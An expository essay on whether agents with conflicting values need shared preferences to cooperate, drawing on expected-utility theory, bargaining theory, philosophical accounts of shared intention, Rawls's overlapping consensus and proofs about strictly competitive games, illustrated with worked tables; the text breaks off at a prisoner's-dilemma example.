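# Cooperation between agents with conflicting values: whether common ground is needed

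## The question and the terms it depends on

Agents with conflicting values often cooperate. For example, rival firms agree on technical standards, and armies at war exchange prisoners. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have long asked what such agents must share before they can cooperate. A common answer is that they need at least some common ground, something they all rank the same way. How demanding this requirement is depends on what counts as conflict and who counts as an agent.

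Vera and Tom are neighbours with a large tree on the boundary between their gardens. Vera wants to keep the tree and Tom wants to fell it. They can't both get what they want, yet neighbours in this position often settle. Another man, while enraged, ends a friendship that he valued the day before and will value again next week. His preference has reversed as completely as if another person had taken over, but he is still one man, and he ends the friendship with his own voice and his own knowledge of what will hurt. If Vera and Tom need common ground before they can act together, do the enraged man and his calmer self need it too?

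### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats a preference as an agent's judgment that one option is more desirable than another, by the agent's own standards. A ranking alone doesn't show how strongly the agent prefers one option to another, so decision theorists infer this by asking about lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability.

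Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares whether she gets Bangkok or the lottery. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

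John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this procedure works for every lottery if the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: for any option that lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it.
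- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into two lotteries leaves their order as it was.

An agent who meets all four ranks lotteries by their expected utility, for some utility function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome.

The utility function is not unique, because any function *au* + *b* with *a* greater than zero represents the same preferences. Since probabilities sum to one, the expected utility of every lottery changes from *EU* to *a* × *EU* + *b*, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. The traveller's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 become 1, 4 and 5 under 4*u* + 1, and −1, −1/4 and 0 under *u* − 1. Bangkok's utility is positive on two of these scales and negative on the third, but she makes the same choices on all of them. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

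Here, two agents' utilities "differ in sign" when the agents rank two outcomes in opposite ways. Vera's utility for keeping the tree minus her utility for felling it is positive, while the same difference for Tom is negative. These signs are the same on any scale, because the constant *b* drops out of the subtraction and a positive *a* cannot flip the result. The signs of the utilities themselves have no meaning, since adding a constant to either function can reverse them.

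It can also mean falling on opposite sides of a baseline, provided that someone states the baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a privileged zero would require further assumptions about which option should be assigned zero. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) made such an assumption for two people who may or may not strike a deal by assigning zero to the prospect of no cooperation. Positive numbers then represent outcomes better than no deal and negative numbers represent worse ones, though the unit remains arbitrary.

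The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may agree on the order of the three cities and on the 3/4, even though one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. In the tables below, readers can therefore compare figures only within a column.

People do not always meet the four conditions. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, many people prefer a sure $2400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2500, a 66 per cent chance of $2400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2400. No utility function yields both choices, because the first pair of options is the second pair with a 66 per cent chance of $2400 added to each. People who choose this way still have rankings, which are enough for the argument for common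 ground, but exact opposition, defined below, requires all four conditions.

### How far opposition can go

Suppose Vera and Tom will go to court if they cannot settle, and both would find a lawsuit worse than either outcome for the tree.

| Outcome | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tree | 10 | 4 |
| Fell the tree | 4 | 10 |
| Lawsuit | 0 | 0 |

They rank keeping and felling in opposite ways, but they agree on the other two pairs of outcomes, since each prefers even the other's victory to the lawsuit. Their opposition is partial, meaning that they rank some pairs of outcomes in opposite ways and others alike.

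Two people can disagree on every issue and still be only partly opposed. Suppose Tom also wants to rehearse with his band at home in the evenings and Vera wants quiet, so they now disagree about both the tree and the noise. Vera cares four times as much about the tree as about the noise, while Tom cares four times as much about the rehearsals as about the tree. Assume that each person's utilities for the two issues add up, and that a court would in effect decide each issue by a coin toss.

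| Outcome | Vera | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tree, no rehearsals | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the tree, rehearsals | 8 | 8 |
| Fell the tree, no rehearsals | 2 | 2 |
| Fell the tree, rehearsals | 0 | 10 |
| A coin toss on each issue | 5 | 5 |

Vera and Tom want different things on every issue, but both prefer an informal agreement, in which the tree stays and the band plays, to the coin tosses. The trade works because each gives up what matters less to them for what matters more. It doesn't require comparing how strongly Vera cares with how strongly Tom does.

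Exactly opposed agents cannot make such a trade, because one agent's utility is the negative of the other's, up to a change of unit and zero point. The table shows two versions of Tom in a case that leaves out the band and adds pruning the tree as a possible outcome.

| Outcome | Vera | Tom, exactly opposed | Tom, fairly content with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tree | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prune it | 6 | 4 | 8 |
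| Fell it | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Even chance of keeping or felling | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When Tom is exactly opposed to Vera, each of his utilities is ten minus hers. Any lottery that raises her expected utility lowers his, so the two never strictly prefer the same option in a pair. None of his utilities is negative, which shows again that the sign of a utility means little. When Tom is fairly content with pruning, he still ranks the three outcomes in the reverse of Vera's order, but they both prefer pruning to an even chance of keeping or felling.

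So two players can rank the outcomes in opposite orders without being exactly opposed. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that a game that is adversarial in its plain outcomes can stop being adversarial once the players can randomise. They also prove that if the players rank randomised choices in opposite orders too, one player's utility must be the negative of the other's in the sense just given.

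### Gains over no agreement

What the agents can achieve together depends on the disagreement point, bargaining theorists' term for what happens if they fail to agree. A mutual gain is an available outcome that every agent prefers to the disagreement point. A Pareto improvement on an outcome is weaker, since it only has to make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

Nash illustrated a mutual gain with two men, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Both men value every item, so they have opposing preferences about who gets each one. In Nash's solution, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Using the values Nash assigned to the goods, Bill's holdings rise from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11, each on his own scale. Nash also required that rational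 bargainers not settle for a deal if another available deal would give both of them more. He allowed the bargain to be a lottery, so two people may both gain in expectation from an agreement that ends up benefiting only one of them.

The parties to a bargain can also be sub-agents, which are parts or temporal stages of a larger agent that a theorist models as having their own preferences. The online essay *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict* gives the example of Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good family member and whose family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses tends to persist as guilt and create pressure to compensate later, perhaps through a donation to an animal charity, which is why the essay treats the two as competing agents. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) define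 a subagent more formally as a probability distribution over outcomes. They start from the observation that people hold conflicting inner tendencies and still act as one coherent agent. Both usages leave open whether a mind really contains such parts, but they make it possible to ask about the parts what Nash asked about Bill and Jack.

The essay *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which two parties' vetoes block a mutual gain and a contract recovers it. John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. The contract benefits both only in expectation, because John does badly if they are offered anchovy but never pepperoni.

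### The argument for common ground

With these terms fixed, the case for common ground takes four steps:

1. To cooperate is to follow a joint plan.
2. Each party follows the plan only if its own preferences favour doing so.
3. So some available outcome must be better for each party than no agreement.
4. So the parties need common ground, meaning at least one pair of outcomes or lotteries that all of them strictly rank the same way.

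Economists call the condition in step 4 minimal agreement. (Linguists use "common ground" for a different notion, the background information that people in a conversation presume they share, which Stalnaker (2002) traces to the philosopher Paul Grice and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) surveys.)

Step 4 follows from step 3 because everyone ranks the better outcome above the disagreement point, so there is at least one pair of outcomes they rank alike. Step 3 does not follow from step 4. Suppose the law protects the tree unless both neighbours consent to its removal, and the only proposal is to fell it. Vera already has her favourite outcome, keeping the tree. She and Tom still agree that a lawsuit would be worse than anything else, but that agreement gives her no reason to consent. Common ground is therefore at most necessary for cooperation,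 which also requires an achievable mutual gain.

The argument is more likely to fail in its premises. Premise 1 uses "cooperation" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Tuomela's *What is Cooperation?* counts drivers who follow the traffic rules as cooperating, although they do not always act jointly in his sense. A shared plan does not guarantee cooperation either. *Cooperation*, an essay on shared intentions, cautions against inferring that people who act on a shared intention must be cooperating. The argument therefore concerns cooperation in the stricter sense of acting on a joint plan that each party's own preferences give it reason to follow.

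Premise 2 resembles a view in political philosophy. Contractarians see justice as mutual advantage, and Stark's *Contractarianism and cooperation* describes them as therefore holding that justice has a rational basis only when each person can expect to gain from it. The word "favour" needs care, though, because someone who is indifferent between the plan and no agreement might go along with it without losing anything. The plan could then be a Pareto improvement without being a mutual gain, so Step 3 follows only if indifference is not reason enough to take part. Step 3 also doesn't show that the plan is fair, since a party with a very bad disagreement point will gain from almost any deal.

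Nothing in the four lines supports the stronger conclusion, which many people draw, that cooperating parties need a shared goal, an outcome that every one of them wants for its own sake. Vera can let the band play without caring at all about music. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, the writer has serious reservations about human colonisation of space but would let others pursue it because they care about it a great deal, in the hope that they will consider safeguards against future suffering in return. The writer holds that such a compromise does not depend on giving the other side's aims any intrinsic weight.

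The enraged man looks like a counterexample even to the weaker conclusion. While enraged, he carries out a plan to end the friendship, relying throughout on memories and skills he shares with his calmer self. But his calmer self, whose preferences he held yesterday and will hold again next week, would prefer to leave the friendship alone.

If the calmer self is a party to the plan, premise 2 is doubtful, because one party contributes to an outcome that goes against its own preferences. The problem also arises without rage. Rachlin (2002), in *Altruism and selfishness*, describes the more ordinary case of a person who at any given moment accepts another drink but prefers being sober to being drunk over the next few days.

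## Four things agents can share: a goal, a ranking, a trade or a set of rules

The argument for common ground ends in a modest requirement: all the parties must rank at least one pair of outcomes or lotteries the same way. People often mean something more demanding by "common ground", and sometimes something less. The phrase can name at least four conditions, listed here roughly from the most agreement in values to the least:

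- Identical utilities: the agents rank every outcome and every lottery alike. Two mountain rescuers search different valleys for a lost walker, and each cares only about how soon someone finds her.
- One ranking in common: the agents conflict over much else but agree on at least one pair of outcomes. Vera and Tom disagree about the tree, but each would rather give way than go to court.
- A trade: the agents disagree on every issue but care about the issues to different degrees, so a package suits them both. Vera keeps her tree and Tom's band rehearses.
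- Rules only: the agents agree on a procedure and on nothing else. If Vera and Tom do end up in court, each tries to defeat the other, but both call witnesses and accept the verdict.

The order is rough because a trade that both sides want is itself a kind of shared ranking: both rank the package above no deal. The difference is that when Vera and Tom both dread the lawsuit, they agree about a single thing, whereas when they trade, they agree only about the combination of the tree and the noise, not about either one separately.

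The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner analyzed teams with identical utilities in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Team members have the same interests but different information, so the only problem is deciding what each should look for, report and do. Even identical values don't guarantee success, since two rescuers may search the same valley if their radios fail. Sharing a goal requires less agreement than having identical utilities. The rescuers can both want to find a lost walker for her own sake and still disagree about how much danger to accept in the search.

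### Sharing an intention for different reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts a pair of cases devised by the philosopher John Searle. In the first, people scattered around a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In the second, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together. Since the movements are the same, many philosophers look for the difference in what the people intend. If acting together required common values, those values should appear in the intentions.

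They don't turn up in the best-known account. The philosopher Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston and builds it from five conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. Neither plans to throw the other into the boot of a car.
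3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each person's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and leaves open whether they are necessary. The detailed plans have to fit together but need not be the same. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, two people want to wash the dishes together. Their plans fit if one insists on a certain detergent and the other on hot water, but not if each insists on a different detergent.

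Cooperation then follows from ordinary rationality. Someone who intends to achieve something must take the necessary steps and avoid plans that would prevent it. If I intend that we both get to Boston and you can't manage your luggage, my intention gives me a reason to help you, even if I don't like you or approve of why you are going.

Bratman says that the travellers may have different reasons for the trip. But the fourth condition requires something to tie their intentions together, and he suggests that the trip may be no fun alone, that each may need the other's help to board the plane, or that they may have exchanged promises. In the first two cases the travellers share a ranking, since each prefers going together to going alone or not getting there. In the third they may not, because people sometimes keep promises against their wishes.

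Christine Korsgaard requires more, holding that people who interact must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves too, and Raimo Tuomela's later work requires reasons that the whole group shares. Against them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites legislators from rival parties who pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Bratman's account allows for this case because it doesn't require motives to fit together, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out. Korsgaard could reply that the legislators at least share a respect for the legislative process. Some no doubt do, but a legislator who values the process only for the laws it yields can vote for the same bill.

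There is a limit to how far motives can differ. If one person joins in mainly to gain control over the other, it is doubtful that they are sharing an activity. But this limit concerns how the participants treat each other, and people with very different values can respect it.

### Commitments that go against both parties' wishes

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Margaret Gilbert (2022) separates joint action from personal preference much more sharply. She calls a goal collective when people are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", that is, to act as far as they can like a single agent with that goal. In the basic case, they create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it. None of them can then cancel it alone, unless they have an understanding to the contrary.

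Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can rightly rebuke him and demand that he go on, but a passer-by can't. Now suppose each has privately decided not to finish the trip. Marta plans to start a nasty quarrel about halfway there, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that reaching the bank is still their collective goal, and that it may even prevail over their private plans.

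Marta and José don't share an intention under Bratman's conditions, because neither intends that they reach the bank. Bratman also doubts that acting together always involves obligations. He argues that four musicians who had been reading Ayn Rand could play a string quartet even if each insisted that they owed the others nothing.

Marta and José have common ground, since both would rather give up the walk than finish it. But this shared ranking counts against the plan they are carrying out, and neither has told the other. Their case bears on premise 2 of the argument, that each party follows a plan only if its own preferences favour doing so. If Marta walks on because she would hate José's rebuke, her preferences do favour walking, once they cover the rebuke as well as the bank. Gilbert thinks that the possibility of rebuke partly moves her, but that the commitment itself also gives her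 a reason that her inclinations alone cannot outweigh. If Gilbert is right, people can act together on a plan that none of them prefers. Premise 2 would then be false of acting together in general, and the argument would cover only the narrower kind of cooperation that it defines.

### Opponents in the ring and at the board

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) argues that people can be hostile to each other within a higher-level form of cooperation. Two prizefighters are trying to hurt each other, but they have to cooperate in having a fight before either can try to win it. Searle says the same of opposing litigants, and even of two professors who trade insults at a cocktail party. By contrast, a man who creeps up on another in an alley and hits him is not cooperating with his victim.

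Searle thinks that the higher-level intention has the form "we intend" and that no set of individual intentions and beliefs adds up to it. He imagines business-school graduates who have read Adam Smith. Each selfishly pursues profit and believes that by doing so he is doing his part to help humanity, but they are not acting together. Bratman builds shared intentions out of individual ones. On either view, two boxers can share the intention to hold a fight even if one wants the title and the other wants the money.

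Boxers still have some interests in common during the fight, since both would rather lose than be crippled. A shared interest is harder to find between chess players during a game. In a tournament, a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the two players' scores always add up to 1. If each cares only about their own expected score, their interests are exactly opposed, and no move can improve the prospects of both.

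Chess opponents do share the rules, and Searle's account explains why these matter even to a player who only wants to win. Some rules regulate an activity that could exist without them, as the rule to drive on the right regulates driving. Searle calls the rules of chess constitutive because they make it possible to play chess at all. Sweeping the other player's king off the board is not checkmate, so a player who wants to win at chess already has a reason to follow most of its rules. Monaco, in *Together After All*, includes this in a definition of competitive games, in which each player aims to win, takes part without coercion and intends to follow the norms of the game.

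Agents can share a set of rules without fully cooperating. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, classes chess and boxing as joint intentional actions but not as fully cooperative ones, because cooperative partners coordinate their intentions all the way down to the action. Chess players' plans agree on the board, the time and the order of moves, but conflict beyond that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman accepts that his account needs a qualification for competitive games.

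The rules also don't explain why anyone sits down to play. For that we need to add the possibility that no game takes place. Suppose Ada and Boris have these utilities:

| Outcome | Ada | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Ada wins | 10 | 2 |
| Draw | 6 | 6 |
| Boris wins | 2 | 10 |
| No game | 0 | 0 |

Over the three possible results, each player's utility is twelve minus the other's, so they are exactly opposed. But each would rather lose than not play, so their opposition is only partial when not playing is included as a fourth outcome. Both could expect to gain from playing even if each preferred staying at home to losing. For example, if staying at home were worth 5 to each and they were evenly matched, playing would have an expected utility of 6 for both.

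If not playing were worth 6 to each player, the same as a draw, the two would be exactly opposed over all four outcomes. Any chances that raised Ada's expected utility above 6 would lower Boris's below it, so they could never both prefer to play if they agreed about the chances. When two such opponents agree about the chances and both prefer to play, at least one must want something from the game besides the result, perhaps pleasure or a fee.

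The game itself can be a shared goal, as it is for two amateurs who love chess. But suppose Ada plays for pleasure and Boris for an appearance fee, and he would gladly take the same money to stay at home. He wants the game to happen only as a means, so the two have common ground without a shared goal. If we call the game their shared goal just because both intend it to take place, then the parties to any joint plan share the goal of carrying it out, and the claim that cooperation needs a shared goal becomes trivial.

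### Whether a society can run on rules alone

Many people also cooperate under rules they had no part in choosing. The essay *Cooperation* describes assembly-line employees who work well with each other and their boss by doing what their roles require. They may not care about the firm's profits or know what their work contributes to the product. The essay concludes that people can cooperate without being committed to the same goal or plan. The employees presumably care about their wages, so the firm relies on a trade as well as on rules.

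Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, make a similar claim about whole societies in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, a paper on how AI systems should behave among people who disagree. They argue that stable coexistence rests on conventions, norms and institutions, and they reject the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations cross a city safely. Opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws without aligning their values if they follow its procedures.

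People can follow a rule without approving of it. Leibo and colleagues mention litigants who accept a judgment against them because they consider the process valid, citizens who obey a law they dislike because the state enforces it, powerful groups that benefit from the system, and people who carry on as before.

They also doubt that a shared goal achieves much by itself. Even if everyone supports preventing human extinction, turning that goal into policy means deciding which costs are acceptable and which aspects of human life are essential to preserve. People disagree about both, so the effort may never start, and if it does, some will leave the work to others.

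These examples are good evidence that a society can do without agreement on a single ethics, but much weaker evidence that it can do without any overlap in values. Drivers going to different places, for example, all prefer arriving to crashing. Leibo and colleagues concede that the institutions protecting pluralism often rely on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes.

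The political philosopher John Rawls thought the overlap had to go further for the rules to last. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he used the term *modus vivendi* for an arrangement that each side keeps only because it currently serves its interests. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so toleration between them was only a truce. In bargaining theory, toleration benefited both sides while the alternative, or disagreement point, was a war that neither expected to win. Once one side became strong enough to win, it would prefer war.

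Rawls contrasted this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons found in their own outlook. They would keep to those principles even if their own side became dominant. He thought that free institutions would produce lasting disagreement about religion and the good life. He and Leibo and colleagues therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest, but they still disagree about whether enough people must support the rules on principle or whether interest, habit and force are sufficient.

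To address the problem of shifting power, Leibo and colleagues propose spreading authority over many overlapping centres so that no group can come to dominate. They regard shared procedural norms as products of history that people defend because they work, not as timeless values. A follower of Rawls can reply that a rising group will want to change the rules that spread authority, and that only members who believe in those rules will resist a change that benefits their own group.

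Rawls answered the charge that an overlapping consensus was utopian by arguing that it could grow out of a *modus vivendi*. People who first accept toleration as a truce may come to value the institutions that maintain it, and may adjust their other beliefs where they conflict with those institutions. If so, agreement in values is partly a result of living under the rules, and people can begin to cooperate without that agreement. Rawls's objection to a *modus vivendi* is then about how long cooperation will last once the balance of power changes.

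### Which condition the argument supports

The numbered argument is about whether agents can cooperate at all, and it supports only one of the four conditions, that the agents have one ranking in common. It doesn't support a need for identical utilities, which Ada and Boris plainly lack. It doesn't require a trade either, since Vera and Tom might settle just to stay out of court, though any trade that both sides want includes a common ranking.

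Shared rules are enough only if each party prefers acting under them to what would happen otherwise. People who follow rules because it serves their interests or because they respect the process usually have this preference. Those who follow them out of habit, without thinking, may have no preference either way. A man who hates a law but obeys it out of fear does prefer obedience to prison, and the state usually prefers his obedience to the expense of locking him up.

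Philosophers disagree about whether obeying out of fear can be cooperation. *Cooperation* excludes coerced activity because coercion undermines a participant's agency. Blomberg allows threats that change a person's incentives and excludes only brute force. For example, someone handcuffed to a broken oven door to keep it shut is not cooking together with the person who handcuffed them. The man who obeys out of fear can be cooperating by Blomberg's standard but not by the essay's, even though the shared ranking is the same under both.

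## Exact opposition and everything short of it

Two agents who both meet the four conditions on preferences have common ground unless one of them is indifferent to everything or their utilities are exactly opposed. In every other case, there is some pair of outcomes or lotteries that both strictly rank the same way, though they often can't make use of it.

### The theorem on strictly competitive games

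Game theorists call a two-person game strictly competitive if the players always have opposite preferences. Whenever one player prefers X to Y, the other prefers Y to X, and if one is indifferent, so is the other. The definition covers lotteries as well as plain outcomes. According to the theorem, a game is strictly competitive exactly when the players' utilities satisfy

*u*₂ = −*a* × *u*₁ + *b*

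at every outcome, for some number *a* greater than zero and some number *b*. For Vera and the exactly opposed Tom, *a* was 1 and *b* was 10.

If the formula holds, the players' preferences are opposite, because whatever raises *u*₁ lowers *u*₂. Conversely, suppose their preferences are opposite. Reversing player one's ranking of lotteries then gives player two's ranking, so −*u*₁ and *u*₂ both represent player two's preferences. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ only in their unit and zero point, so the formula holds.

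That short proof assumes that the players have opposite preferences over every possible lottery. But players who act separately can't produce every lottery. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if their choices match. If each tosses a coin in private, they can't produce two heads half the time and two tails the other half. The theorem still holds if we know only that the players have opposite preferences over the lotteries they can produce separately, but this is harder to prove.

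Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa relied on the theorem in *Games and Decisions* (1957) to treat all games between adversaries as zero-sum games, in which the two utilities add up to zero. Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in a 1987 survey but gave no proof. In 2009 Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou complained in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* that the textbooks gave none either, and supplied two proofs for games with finitely many actions. Roberto Raimondo extended the result in 2023 to games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions. Khan and colleagues then proved a more general version that includes both earlier results.

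One of the proofs by Adler and colleagues starts with a table of player one's gains and a table of player two's losses, both rescaled so that their entries run from 0 to 1. The two tables must have their 1s in the same cells, and likewise their 0s, or else some change would help one player without hurting the other. If the tables differed anywhere, there would be a cell where the gap between them was largest. By gradually shifting probability from a cell with a 0 to a cell with a 1, the players could reach a mixture that gave player one the same gain as that cell. Since their preferences are opposite, player two would also be indifferent between the mixture and the cell, so the average gap over the mixture would equal the largest gap. But the mixture gives some weight to a cell where the gap is zero, so its average gap must be smaller. The tables must therefore be identical.

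"Zero-sum" is a misleading name for these games, as the online essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out. If we multiply Alice's utilities in matching pennies by 100, the two players' utilities no longer add up to a constant, yet the game is the same. If we plot each outcome of such a game with one player's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, all the points lie on one downward-sloping straight line, and this remains true after rescaling.

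The essay also warns against confusing utilities with resources. A thief who steals a ring gains exactly the ring that the owner loses. But if the thief can sell it elsewhere for only $50 and the owner would pay $500 to have it back, both would prefer that the thief sell it back for $200.

With three players, a zero-sum game no longer rules out cooperation. We can turn any two-person game into a three-person zero-sum game by adding a player whose utility is minus the sum of the other two players' utilities. No change can benefit all three, but the original two may still gain a lot by working together.

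### Why exact opponents have nothing to negotiate

Exactly opposed agents never both prefer one option to another, so they can never both gain from an agreement, and promises between them are useless. Suppose Vera and Tom are exactly opposed, and she offers him something in return for a concession. He will accept only if the whole deal is better for him than no agreement. But then it is worse for her, so she has no reason to offer it.

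Threats fail in a similar way. Suppose Vera threatens to do something unless Tom gives in. He will give in only if he prefers giving in to her carrying out the threat. But because their preferences are exactly opposed, she would then prefer to carry it out, so she has no reason to demand that he give in.

Exact opponents also have little use for talking. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a player in a zero-sum game doesn't even need to know who the opponent is. In matching pennies, Alice can toss a coin and win half the time on average, whatever Bob does. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, state the general result that in any Nash equilibrium of a strictly competitive game, each player gets exactly what they could guarantee themselves against the most damaging opponent.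 A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

A player in such a game therefore cannot profit by giving up an option in advance, since fewer options never raise the payoff a player can guarantee. In partial conflicts, giving up options can help a great deal. Schelling describes how a state can make a threat believable by stretching a "trip wire" across an enemy's path, which commits the state to respond if the enemy advances.

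### Why anything less leaves common ground

Ines and Paul work in different towns and are choosing a home together. House A is near her work, house C is near his, and house B is in between.

| Outcome | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| House A | 10 | 0 |
| House B | 8 | 8 |
| House C | 0 | 10 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 |

They rank the three houses in opposite orders but, as with pruning the tree, both prefer the middle option to the coin toss. B is worth 8 to each of them, and the toss is worth 5. If B were worth only 2 to each, they would still have common ground, because both would prefer the toss. They would have none only if B's point lay exactly on the line between A and C, for example if B were worth 8 to Ines and 2 to Paul.

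The same reasoning works for any two agents and any finite list of outcomes, as long as neither agent is indifferent to everything and the two are not exactly opposed.

1. Take the outcomes that the first agent ranks best and worst. For every outcome, some lottery between these two is exactly as good for the first agent. Ines, for example, is indifferent between B and an 80 per cent chance of A with a 20 per cent chance of C.
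2. Suppose the second agent is also indifferent between each outcome and its matching lottery. Then all the outcomes lie on one straight line when we plot the two utilities. The line can't be flat, because the second agent would be indifferent to everything, and it can't slope downwards, because the agents would be exactly opposed. So it slopes upwards, and the agents agree about everything.
3. Otherwise, for at least one outcome, the second agent strictly prefers either the outcome or its matching lottery. Paul values B at 8 and the matching lottery at only 2.
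4. Add a small chance of the first agent's best outcome to the option that the second agent prefers, and the same chance of the first agent's worst outcome to the other option. The first agent is no longer indifferent and now prefers the same option as the second. If the added chance is small enough, the second agent's preference doesn't change.

With an added chance of 10 per cent, Ines values the first option at 8.2 and the second at 7.2, and Paul values them at 7.2 and 2.8. Both now strictly prefer the first.

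The proof depends on lotteries because Ines and Paul disagree about every pair of houses. Schelling had already noted in 1960 that such people may be able to cooperate by randomising, unless the outcomes lie on a straight line.

### Opponents on every issue

Conflicts over several issues are even less likely to involve exact opposition. Suppose two districts, North and South, share a budget and are considering two projects, a bridge in North (X) and a tram in South (Y). We assume that building neither has a value of zero and that the values of the two projects add up.

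| Decision | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Build neither | 0 | 0 |
| Build X only | 3 | −1 |
| Build Y only | −1 | 3 |
| Build both | 2 | 2 |

Each district opposes the other's project, yet each gains 2 if they build both. If only the bridge were up for decision, the districts would be exactly opposed, because they rank building it and not building it in opposite ways, and two such outcomes always lie on a downward-sloping line. The same is true of the tram, but its line has a different slope. South loses 1 for every 3 that North gains from the bridge, whereas North loses 1 for every 3 that South gains from the tram.

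Schelling noted that two pure conflicts leave room for negotiation unless their slopes, the ratios of one side's gain to the other's loss, are the same. If the tram were instead worth −3 to North and 1 to South, building both projects would leave each district at zero, with no trade to make. People who disagree about ten issues are therefore exactly opposed only if the ratio is the same on all ten. Vera and Tom could trade the tree for the rehearsals because their ratios on the two issues differed.

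Total gains can exceed total losses and still leave one side worse off. If the figures in the table were millions of dollars, the bridge alone would bring a total gain of 2 million, but South would lose 1 million. The essay *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* warns against confusing a total gain with a gain for everyone. North could pay South 2 million in compensation, and then both would come out ahead. But that works only if North's gain is transferable, both sides know how large the gains and losses are, and North can make a binding commitment to pay before the bridge is built.

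### How opposition varies from one proposal to another

Two parties can be more opposed at one proposal than at another. Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, measure this by comparing the directions in which each party would most like to move from a given proposal. If the directions are exactly opposite, the parties are in strict opposition at that point. If not, opposition is strong when the directions are more than a right angle apart and weak otherwise. Under either strong or weak opposition, some small change to the proposal would benefit both parties.

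Their example is an invented negotiation between a trade union and a company's management over salary and the number of widgets workers must make before they earn a bonus. The union wants a high salary and a low number, and management wants the reverse. They settle on a salary of $4,700 and 3,300 widgets. An analyst then finds another settlement that both sides prefer, but they stay with the first. The managers doubt that anyone can say precisely how they weigh salary against widgets.

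Real negotiators also miss mutual gains. In one experiment that Kersten and Noronha cite, only 10 per cent of 90 pairs reached an efficient settlement, meaning that no available alternative was better for one side without being worse for the other. In another, students who saw an efficient alternative to their own agreement did not want to switch.

When negotiators reach an efficient settlement, they can look like exact opponents. If the settlement isn't at the limit of what the constraints allow, any small change that helps one side hurts the other. The parties have already made use of everything they had in common by then, so someone who saw only the last hour of the talks might conclude that they had no shared interests.

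### When common ground is not enough

For the same reason, two agents can share a ranking and still have nothing to agree on if the status quo is already efficient, as it was when the law protected Vera's tree.

In other cases both sides could gain, but neither can trust the other to do its part. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In one version, two farmers, Hana and Luis, share a well that is running low.

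| | Luis saves water | Luis pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| Hana saves water | Hana 2, Luis 2 | Hana 0, Luis 3 |
| Hana pumps freely | Hana 3, Luis 0 | Hana 1, Luis 1 |

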